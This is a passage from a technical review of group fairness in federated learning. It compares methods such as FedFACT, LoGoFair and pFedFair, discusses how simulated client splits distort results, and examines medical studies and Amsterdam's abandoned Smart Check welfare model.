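| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.7% / 0.277 / 0.359 | 84.5% / 0.177 / 0.231 | 89.1% / 0.144 / 0.131 | 72.5% / 0.216 / 0.219 |
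| Duan and colleagues' linear program | 64.5% / 0.059 / 0.094 | 81.1% / 0.026 / 0.059 | 85.6% / 0.031 / 0.058 | 69.0% / 0.047 / 0.069 |
| FedFACT during training | 61.2% / 0.041 / 0.073 | 82.0% / 0.001 / 0.040 | 86.2% / 0.038 / 0.047 | 68.3% / 0.049 / 0.049 |
| FedFACT after training | 67.3% / 0.014 / 0.064 | 82.7% / 0.013 / 0.027 | 87.1% / 0.009 / 0.017 | 71.2% / 0.006 / 0.020 |

When applied after training, FedFACT was 1.5 to 2.8 points more accurate than the linear program and had smaller fairness gaps on every dataset. This would be expected if moving cut-offs loses less accuracy than reversing decisions at random.

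In a harder test, the link between group and outcome also differed across clients. FedFACT applied after training was then 4.7 points less accurate than FedAvg on COMPAS and 4.0 points less accurate on Adult, about twice the losses in the earlier test. The losses on CelebA and ENEM hardly changed.

These comparisons don't include LoGoFair, but its own tests used three of the same datasets with five clients. Compared with FedAvg, LoGoFair lost 1.7 points of accuracy on Adult, 1.6 on ENEM and 2.2 on CelebA. FedFACT, when applied after training, lost 1.8, 1.3 and 2.1 points. LoGoFair's remaining gaps were somewhat larger than FedFACT's, at 0.020 globally and 0.049 locally on Adult. The tests divided the data differently, so they don't establish which method is better.

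Both methods reveal little to the server. For demographic parity, LoGoFair represents λ with two numbers, and the server also needs the size of each group. But a client calculates its change to λ from its contribution to the global gap, so the server could estimate that contribution from the change unless the clients use secure aggregation.

### A fair model for each client

pFedFair trains a shared model for accuracy and a separate fair model for each client. The clients and server together minimise the average over clients of:

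shared model's loss + λ × [client model's loss + fairness penalty + (γ/2) × distance²]

The distance term measures how far the parameters of the client's model are from those of the shared model. It keeps the client's model close to what the whole federation has learned, so a small client doesn't have to rely only on its own records. The fairness penalty applies to the client's model and affects the shared model only indirectly, through the distance term.

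The tests on Adult used one client with 2,000 men and 400 women, and four clients with 400 men and 2,000 women each. The COMPAS tests used one mostly white client and four mostly non-white ones. The gap in the table is the sum of the differences for both possible decisions, so it is twice the usual demographic parity gap.

| Method | Adult, client 1 | Adult, average of other clients | COMPAS, client 1 |
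|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.1% / 0.188 | 87.2% / 0.266 | 65.8% / 0.291 |
| Fair model trained alone | 81.9% / 0.037 | 85.4% / 0.030 | 63.0% / 0.045 |
| FedAvg with a fairness penalty | 81.9% / 0.104 | 86.3% / 0.064 | 63.8% / 0.155 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% / 0.031 | 86.7% / 0.023 | 65.4% / 0.051 |

The results for Adult match the theory. Adding a fairness penalty to FedAvg lowered accuracy by 3.2 points at client 1, whose majority group differs from the overall majority, and by about 1 point at the others. pFedFair lost no more than about half a point in either case and had smaller gaps.

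The other results are weaker evidence. If the sampled people have the usual base rates for Adult, about 86% of those at the four mostly female clients have low incomes. Predicting a low income for everyone there would be almost as accurate as pFedFair and have no gap. The COMPAS test set had 600 records, or about 120 per client, so each client's accuracy has a standard error of around 4 points.

Further tests split Adult among 20 and 50 clients. With 50 clients, pFedFair had an average accuracy of 84.4% and an average gap of 0.043, compared with 75.0% and 0.036 for fair models that each client trained alone. Training alone is a poor option for clients this small, since predicting a low income for everyone would probably be more accurate.

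### Grouping clients by accuracy and fairness

A federation can also train one model for each cluster of clients. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) adapts two existing clustering methods so that clients choose their partners partly by fairness.

In the first, Fair-FCA, the server maintains several models. In each round, every client tests all of them on its own data and picks the one with the lowest value of:

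γ × prediction loss + (1 − γ) × local fairness gap

Each client trains the model it chose further, and the server averages the results within each cluster. For example, suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 and a fairness gap of 0.15 at some client, while another has a loss of 0.24 and a gap of 0.05. The client chooses the more accurate model if γ, the weight on loss relative to the gap, is above about 0.71, and the fairer one otherwise.

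The second method, Fair-FL+HC, starts with ordinary FedAvg. Each client then trains the shared model a little further on its own data. For every pair of clients, the method measures the distance between their parameters and the fairness gaps when each client's model runs on the other's data. It adds the distance, weighted by γ, to the larger of the two gaps, weighted by 1 − γ. It then clusters clients for which this sum is small and runs FedAvg separately in each cluster.

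Yang and colleagues use eight simulated clients to show how γ changes the clusters. Six have similar data, and in four of those the two demographic groups have identical distributions. The other two clients have different data, but also no difference between groups. Both methods put the six similar clients together when γ = 1, and the six clients without group differences together when γ = 0, even though two of the latter have quite different data.

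With γ = 0, the methods used no fairness penalty in training and no correction afterwards, but they reduced local demographic parity gaps about as much as two existing methods, EquiFL and PPFL, and sometimes more. The tests used simulated data, the Adult dataset with five clients, and census data from the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

However, a client with γ = 0 ignores accuracy when it chooses a model, so it could choose one that rejects everybody, which has no fairness gap. The right γ is also hard to know in advance, because in Fair-FL+HC it balances a fairness gap between 0 and 1 against a distance between parameters, which can be much larger.

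### When accuracy and local fairness improve together

Clustering clients for accuracy alone sometimes also reduces local fairness gaps. Yang and colleagues compared models that each client trained alone, FedAvg and five methods that tailor models to clients without considering fairness. They used three prediction tasks from US census data, with states as clients, and measured local demographic parity.

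All the federated methods had smaller gaps between racial groups in predicting employment than models that each state trained alone. In most states, about 10% of the records were from employed non-white people, compared with 35% from employed white people. Sharing a model let each state benefit from other states' examples of the smaller group. Clustering slightly widened the gaps relative to FedAvg because each cluster had fewer of these examples than the whole federation. Training a shared model and then fine-tuning it in each state avoided this problem and gave smaller gaps than FedAvg.

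In the employment data, men and women had similar numbers of records and similar employment rates, and all five tailored methods improved both accuracy and local fairness compared with FedAvg. Yang and colleagues suggest that when men and women have similar data, a model that fits a state's data better also treats them more alike.

The results were different when the models predicted income and the groups were defined by sex. All the federated methods were more accurate than training alone but had larger local gaps, as Chang and Shokri found for FedAvg. The tailored methods had slightly smaller gaps than FedAvg. The share of high earners differed between men and women, so more accurate predictions did not make the selection rates more equal.

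Yang and colleagues also prove that separate models can reduce the overall equal opportunity gap under certain conditions. In their setting, a single feature determines each decision, and two clusters of clients have different best cut-offs. A shared cut-off lies between the two, so it is too strict for the cluster with the lower best cut-off. There, it lowers the disadvantaged group's true positive rate more than the other group's, widening the gap. In the other cluster, the shared cut-off is more lenient than the best one and narrows the gap.

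Whether separate cut-offs reduce the overall gap depends on the size of the clusters. For example, the shared cut-off might widen the gap by 10 points in the first cluster and narrow it by 6 in the second. If both groups are split between the clusters in the same proportions, separate cut-offs reduce the overall gap only when the first cluster contains more than 37.5% of the truly positive people. The conditions for demographic parity are stricter because selection rates also depend on the base rates.

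### Small clients

Small clients can't reliably enforce strict local limits because they measure their gaps imprecisely (see the previous section). If a model selects 30% of both groups, a client needs about 16,800 people in each group to reduce the standard error of the gap to half a percentage point.

The experiments show the same problem. When LoGoFair allowed no global or local gap on Adult, the global gap on new data was 0.004, but the largest local gap was 0.044. Local gaps also grew slightly on two of three datasets as the number of clients rose from 2 to 50. Equalized odds is harder still, because each client must also divide each group by true label.

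The linear program, LoGoFair and FedFACT all let a federation set looser fairness limits for small clients. Methods like pFedFair also help by keeping each client's model close to the shared one, but this improves the predictions more than it improves the measurement of the fairness gap.

### Using the sensitive attribute for decisions

The linear program, LoGoFair and the version of FedFACT for trained models all require a person's group as an input to each decision. A bank may not have this information or may not be allowed to use it. The earlier objection to group-specific cut-offs also applies.

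The version of FedFACT that acts during training avoids this by using the attribute only to train the models. In the tests above, it was 6.2 points less accurate than the other version on COMPAS, 2.9 on ENEM and less than 1 on Adult and CelebA. The two versions differ in other ways, so the missing attribute may not explain the whole accuracy gap. Clients still have to collect the attribute to train the models and check the results.

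### Different treatment at different clients

Adjusting decisions for each client can give similar people different decisions depending on where they go. With the separate cut-offs from the two-hospital example, a patient in group H with a probability of 0.60 is selected at hospital 1 but not at hospital 2. The same is true of a patient in group L with a probability of 0.40. The hospitals treat these patients differently only because of who their other patients are.

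Under the linear program, two people with the same features, group and client can also get different decisions by chance. LoGoFair's cut-offs don't have this problem.

One reply is that independent institutions already make different decisions about similar people. Two banks that train their own models will disagree about some applicants, and few people would expect a federation to eliminate those disagreements. This reply is weaker for hospitals in one network or branches of one company, because a single organisation could apply the same rules everywhere.

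Such an organisation could require global parity as well. In the two-hospital example, this restores the shared cut-offs and lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. But where the clients' base rates or features differ, the best cut-offs may still vary between clients under both limits.

Clustering can also separate clients along demographic lines. When Yang and colleagues divided the Adult dataset among five clients, the accuracy-based clustering method that Fair-FCA builds on put the clients with more white people in one cluster and those with more non-white people in another. If one cluster's model works better than the other's, the difference can create a global gap that doesn't appear in any client's own data, so the federation has to keep measuring that gap.

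## Evidence from real institutions and changed populations

Most of the experiments described so far used public datasets that researchers had divided among simulated clients. Real hospitals and banks may differ from one another in ways that such a division leaves out, and their populations keep changing after training ends.

### Tests on artificial clients

In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning. They searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers published up to December 2024, and included work from networking and economics as well as machine learning. They excluded duplicates, theses, papers in predatory venues, papers they could not access and papers that used "bias" in an unrelated sense. For each remaining paper, they recorded the definition of fairness, the people it concerned,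 the stage at which the method intervened and the datasets used for testing.

Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from their intended field. Most took a dataset designed for ordinary machine learning and split it into clients. Papers on group fairness often cited finance, justice and healthcare as motivation, then used Adult, COMPAS or CelebA. A few used census data with American states as clients, as Chang and Shokri did. Only one paper on group fairness both started from a real application and tested its method on real federated data.

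The 10% figure covers every kind of fairness in the review, including client fairness and rewards for contributing data, so the share for group fairness alone may differ. Data from a relevant field also may not come from real clients, since researchers can split one hospital's records into simulated clients, just as they can with the Adult dataset.

Taik and colleagues accept that these tests are easy to repeat and useful for developing a method, but object that the clients in them differ only in their data. A small clinic may also have slower computers, different legal duties and fewer staff to check the results, and a method that needs every client in every round could leave it out.

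Reviews of medical work differ on how often researchers examine fairness. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* counted 32 of its 38 studies as addressing fairness or bias, but a study could qualify with only a substantive discussion of equity. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, which reviews a narrower field, found that formal assessment of fairness remains uncommon.

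### How a split can create or hide a trade-off

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are truly positive. A perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity on these data without losing any accuracy. To make two very different clients, a researcher then assigns 80% of the positive men, 20% of the negative men, 20% of the positive women and 80% of the negative women to client 1, and everyone else to client 2.

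The base rates at client 1 are now 80% for men and 20% for women, and client 2 has the reverse. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two groups' error rates at each client must add up to at least 60% under local demographic parity. No model can then be more than 70% accurate, so the researcher would report that local fairness lowers accuracy by at least 30 points. The whole loss comes from how the researcher divided the data. Hamman and Dutta used this kind of division in their most extreme split of Adult, which put mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client.

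Other ways of splitting data between clients hide a conflict between local and global fairness. A common method varies the mix of groups between clients but assigns people at random within each group, so the women at every client are similar, apart from chance, and so are the men. If a shared model finds 80% of truly positive men and 70% of truly positive women, it has those same rates at every client, and the gap is 10 points both locally and globally. Such a test can't produce a gap like the one in the earlier two-hospital example, which arose because the model worked better at one hospital.

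Splitting one dataset also gives every client the same definition of the outcome and the same way of recording it, which real banks or hospitals may not share.

### Eye scans and chest X-rays

*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared federated methods on two collections of medical images. The first has scans of 16,681 patients, 49% of whom had glaucoma, from one hospital, Massachusetts Eye and Ear. The researchers divided these patients among three simulated sites with slightly different demographic mixes. The second collection has 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two real sources, CheXpert in California and MIMIC-CXR in Boston.

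They also introduced FairLoRA, which starts from a pretrained image model and trains a small adapter with some separate parameters for each demographic group. The table compares it with FedAvg and PromptFL, neither of which takes groups into account. PromptFL trains only the text prompt given to a pretrained model. The results are for race and come from flat images of the back of the eye at two of the simulated sites.

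| Site and method | AUC, everyone | AUC, Black patients | AUC, white patients | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 2, FedAvg | 74.6% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 23.5 points |
| Site 2, PromptFL | 72.6% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 points |
| Site 2, FairLoRA | 80.2% | 72.7% | 81.2% | 19.8 points |
| Site 3, FedAvg | 74.2% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 19.4 points |
| Site 3, PromptFL | 74.7% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 9.7 points |
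| Site 3, FairLoRA | 78.7% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 28.0 points |

FairLoRA had the highest overall AUC at both sites, but the gain over FedAvg was among white patients. The AUC for Black patients fell by 5.9 points at site 2 and 2.3 points at site 3. The equal opportunity gap narrowed at one site and widened at the other, and PromptFL had a smaller gap at both.

Li, Wen and colleagues prefer a combined score that increases with overall AUC and with the similarity of AUCs across groups. FairLoRA does well on this score, partly because a large gain in overall accuracy can outweigh a difference between groups. A hospital that wants to know whether it misses more glaucoma in one group should look at the difference between groups directly.

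These gaps are imprecise. Each site's test set has only about 90 Asian patients, roughly half of them with glaucoma, so the standard error of their true positive rate is about 6 points. The published tables also list the same two gaps for FedAvg, 23.5 and 19.4 points, on three-dimensional eye scans. The repetition may be a copying error.

The results on chest X-rays were much better. At the Boston site, FairLoRA's AUC was 84.2%, compared with 78.7% for PromptFL. The AUC for Black patients rose from 70.9% to 82.3%, and the equal opportunity gap between racial groups fell from 21.1 to 6.4 points. An adapter that ignored groups reached 80.0% overall but only 69.3% for Black patients, so adapting the model to X-rays probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

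The X-ray tests are better evidence than the eye scans because their images come from two different institutions. But the researchers sampled the images so that 40.5% showed disease at both sites. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39.8% of the Boston images and 10.0% of the Californian ones have no finding in the full collections. Equal prevalence makes the comparison cleaner but removes a difference that a real federation would have to deal with. The tests also leave out FedAvg, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain after ordinary federated training.

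FairLoRA normally needs to know the patient's group to make a prediction. Replacing this information with the groups' shares of the population lowered the AUC on three-dimensional eye scans only from 83.3% to 82.8% and raised the equal opportunity gap from 17.7 to 18.4 points. A hospital that doesn't record race could therefore still use the trained model, although training it would require race data.

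### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Two related studies used 7,425 cases from a North American registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital. All the patients' hearts had started beating again before they reached hospital. The studies' models used age, heart rhythm, ambulance response time and a few other variables to predict whether patients would be discharged with good neurological function.

In *FairFML*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for differences between men and women to federated logistic regression. They divided the registry into four or six sites, either by race and ethnicity or by age. The share of white patients at each site ranged from 48.8% to 88.9% when they divided it by race and ethnicity, and the average age ranged from about 60 to 80 when they divided it by age. Between 7.5% and 12.6% of patients at each site had a good outcome.

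Compared with a centralized model without the penalty, FairFML improved measures of demographic parity and equalized odds by up to 65%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.02. The 65% is the largest improvement across several metrics and experiments. It is also relative, and some of the metrics are ratios, so a 65% improvement could be a gap narrowing from 10 points to 3.5 or the ratio of two groups' selection rates rising from 0.40 to 0.66.

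*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* tested FedIDA, which combines a similar penalty with oversampling of small groups. The study divided the registry among four clients by age and race, and compared groups defined by race and gender. The table shows logistic regression results averaged over the clients.

| Method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | False positive rate gap | Predictive value gap |
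|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 0.877 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.446 |
| Centralized | 0.882 | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| FedAvg | 0.885 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.348 |
| FedAvg with oversampling | 0.874 | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.311 |
| FedIDA | 0.856 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.280 |

Federated training alone hardly changed the demographic parity gap. FedIDA reduced it by 4.1 points and lowered the AUC by 0.029. Oversampling without the penalty achieved most of the reduction in the false positive gap with less than half the loss in AUC, so a hospital mainly worried about false positives might not need the penalty.

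The AUC only partly measures the accuracy lost here. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, whereas the gaps depend on where the cut-off lies. A model could keep its ranking but have a small demographic parity gap because it classifies almost nobody as likely to recover. This probably didn't happen with FedIDA, because the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest also rose, from 0.58 to 0.74. But we can't tell from either study's AUC figures how many more wrong decisions the fairer models made.

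Dividing the registry by age and race produced more realistic clients than a random split would have. Among white men, the share with a good outcome ranged from 9.9% to 19.9% across FedIDA's clients. The division also produced some tiny groups, such as the Hispanic women in one client, who made up 0.9% of it and none of whom had a good outcome. If the clients were about the same size, that client had around 17 Hispanic women, with three or four in the test set.

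All of these sites were simulated. Li, Wu and colleagues say they had no suitable partners for a real federation, and they expect real collaborations to bring further complications.

### When base rates change after training

A model can become less fair without anyone altering it. In the hospital example from the start, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, so the selection rate for a group with base rate *p* is:

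0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

The table shows what happens when one group's base rate rises while the error rates stay fixed. Each cell gives the value for group A, then the value for group B.

| | Base rate | Selection rate | Selection gap | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 20% / 10% | 24% / 17% | 7 points | 67% / 47% |
| More deaths in group A | 30% / 10% | 31% / 17% | 14 points | 77% / 47% |
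| More deaths in group B | 20% / 20% | 24% / 24% | 0 | 67% / 67% |

When base rates change, the gap in selection rates between groups can double or disappear while equalized odds continues to hold. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this in general for cases where only the base rates change and people with the same group and outcome have the same distribution of features as before. The true and false positive rates then can't change, but demographic parity and predictive parity usually stop holding.

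An institution that has adjusted its model to reach demographic parity will keep it after such a change only if the model has no predictive signal or:

change in *p*ₐ × (TPRₐ − FPRₐ) = change in *p*ᵦ × (TPRᵦ − FPRᵦ)

When the model is equally informative in both groups, parity lasts only if the two base rates change by the same number of percentage points. Parity will therefore fail if an illness becomes more common in only one group.

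A hospital can also estimate the new base rates before it knows the outcomes. If the model now flags 31% of group A, the base rate must be (31 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 30%. The hospital can then calculate the new predictive values and choose new cut-offs. Asiaee and Aryan propose a refined version of this procedure. In their tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, it restored demographic parity with little loss of performance.

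All of this depends on the assumption about features. Suppose the extra deaths in group A come from a new variant of the disease with less obvious symptoms, and the model detects only 60% of them. Group A's true positive rate then falls to (20 × 80% + 10 × 60%)/30, or about 73%, and the model no longer satisfies equal opportunity. The estimate of the base rate would also be wrong.

### Other states, later years and new hospitals

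Ding and colleagues introduced the census tasks that many of the federated experiments use in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They examined how the effects of fairness methods varied between American states, and tested models on data from other states or later years.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared theoretical limits on how much fairness can change with data from all 50 states between 2014 and 2018. The limits approximately contained the observed changes in the demographic parity gap. Differences between states looked much more like changes in people's features than changes in base rates, while changes within a state over time looked more like changes in base rates. The calculation with fixed error rates is therefore a better guide to the same state in later years than to a different state, though neither kind of change matched its simple model exactly.

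Moving a model between hospitals can also change its error rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They measured the gap between patient groups in the rate of errors that would delay treatment, which are missed cases for models that detect a disease and sick patients classified as healthy for models that identify healthy patients.

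On new X-rays from the same source, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Methods that discourage models from using demographic information could close such gaps while keeping AUC similar. In detecting an enlarged heart, for example, they removed a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

The improvement in fairness often didn't carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. Models with a higher AUC in Boston reliably had a higher AUC on outside data, but in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, to −0.50, for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped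 by both sex and race.

A change in base rates alone would not have altered the error rates, so the images of patients with the same diagnosis, or the way doctors labelled them, must have differed between hospitals. The same problem would arise if a hospital adopted a federated model that it had not helped to train.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing models whose internal features encode little information about patients' demographics. They measured this by freezing each model's features and training a new predictor to recover age, race or sex from them. Models that encoded less of this information were often the fairest on outside data. This method is useful when outside data aren't available, but a hospital with records from its own patients should measure the fairness gap between groups directly.

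Such tests are still uncommon. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* cites an estimate that only 24% of published studies evaluate their algorithms on patients from elsewhere or compare those results with results on data like the training data. Recent work on fairness under changing populations also relies on simulation. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights Adult and COMPAS to change their mix of groups. For a fixed model, this leaves the selection and error rates within each group unchanged, so it can't reproduce what happened to the X-ray models.

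An apparent change in fairness may also be noise. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a credit dataset, trained a model on each sample, and compared the model's fairness on that sample with its fairness on the full dataset. The measurements varied greatly from sample to sample. An institution that finds a new gap after a few months of use should check how large a gap could arise by chance.

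### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam tested a fairness method on real welfare applicants. Its model, Smart Check, selected applications for investigation, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors. The city chose a fairness metric, closed a gap between groups and then used the model on a new population, though the system was not federated.

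According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from past investigations, more than half of which had labelled the case "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

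The journalists obtained the following results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, and against non-Dutch applicants on every other measure. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the city could not have equalised all of these measures with an imperfect model.

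The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and the city wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It decided against measuring the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this focused too narrowly on efficiency.

In a first test on applications from 2021 and 2022, investigators checked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women.

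The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

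Even before the pilot, the correction widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected when base rates differ. Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. The city had not checked for differences between parents and other applicants.

In 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 new applications through the model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it is unclear how direct the comparison with caseworkers was.

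Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations partly to a cut-off that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. It notes that the city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city's chosen measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by (1 minus the base rate), so it would have changed with the population even if the error rates hadn't.

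But a rough calculation suggests that the change in base rates alone would have left non-Dutch applicants worse off. Suppose the corrected model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group when the base rates were 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Its false positive rates were then about 26% and 35%. If only 7% of new applications in each group deserved investigation, the same false positive rates would lead it to wrongly flag 25% of Dutch and 32% of non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, Dutch applicants fared worse, so the model's error rates had probably changed as well.

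Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 16.4% of the men and 20% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, but the team could not say with confidence that the model didn't discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

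The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to abandon the project in 2022, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also objected, warning that reweighting by nationality might leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

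*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register, now lists the model as out of use. The entry still lists more equal treatment than under the existing process as an advantage, based on tests from before the pilot. Amsterdam has gone back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.
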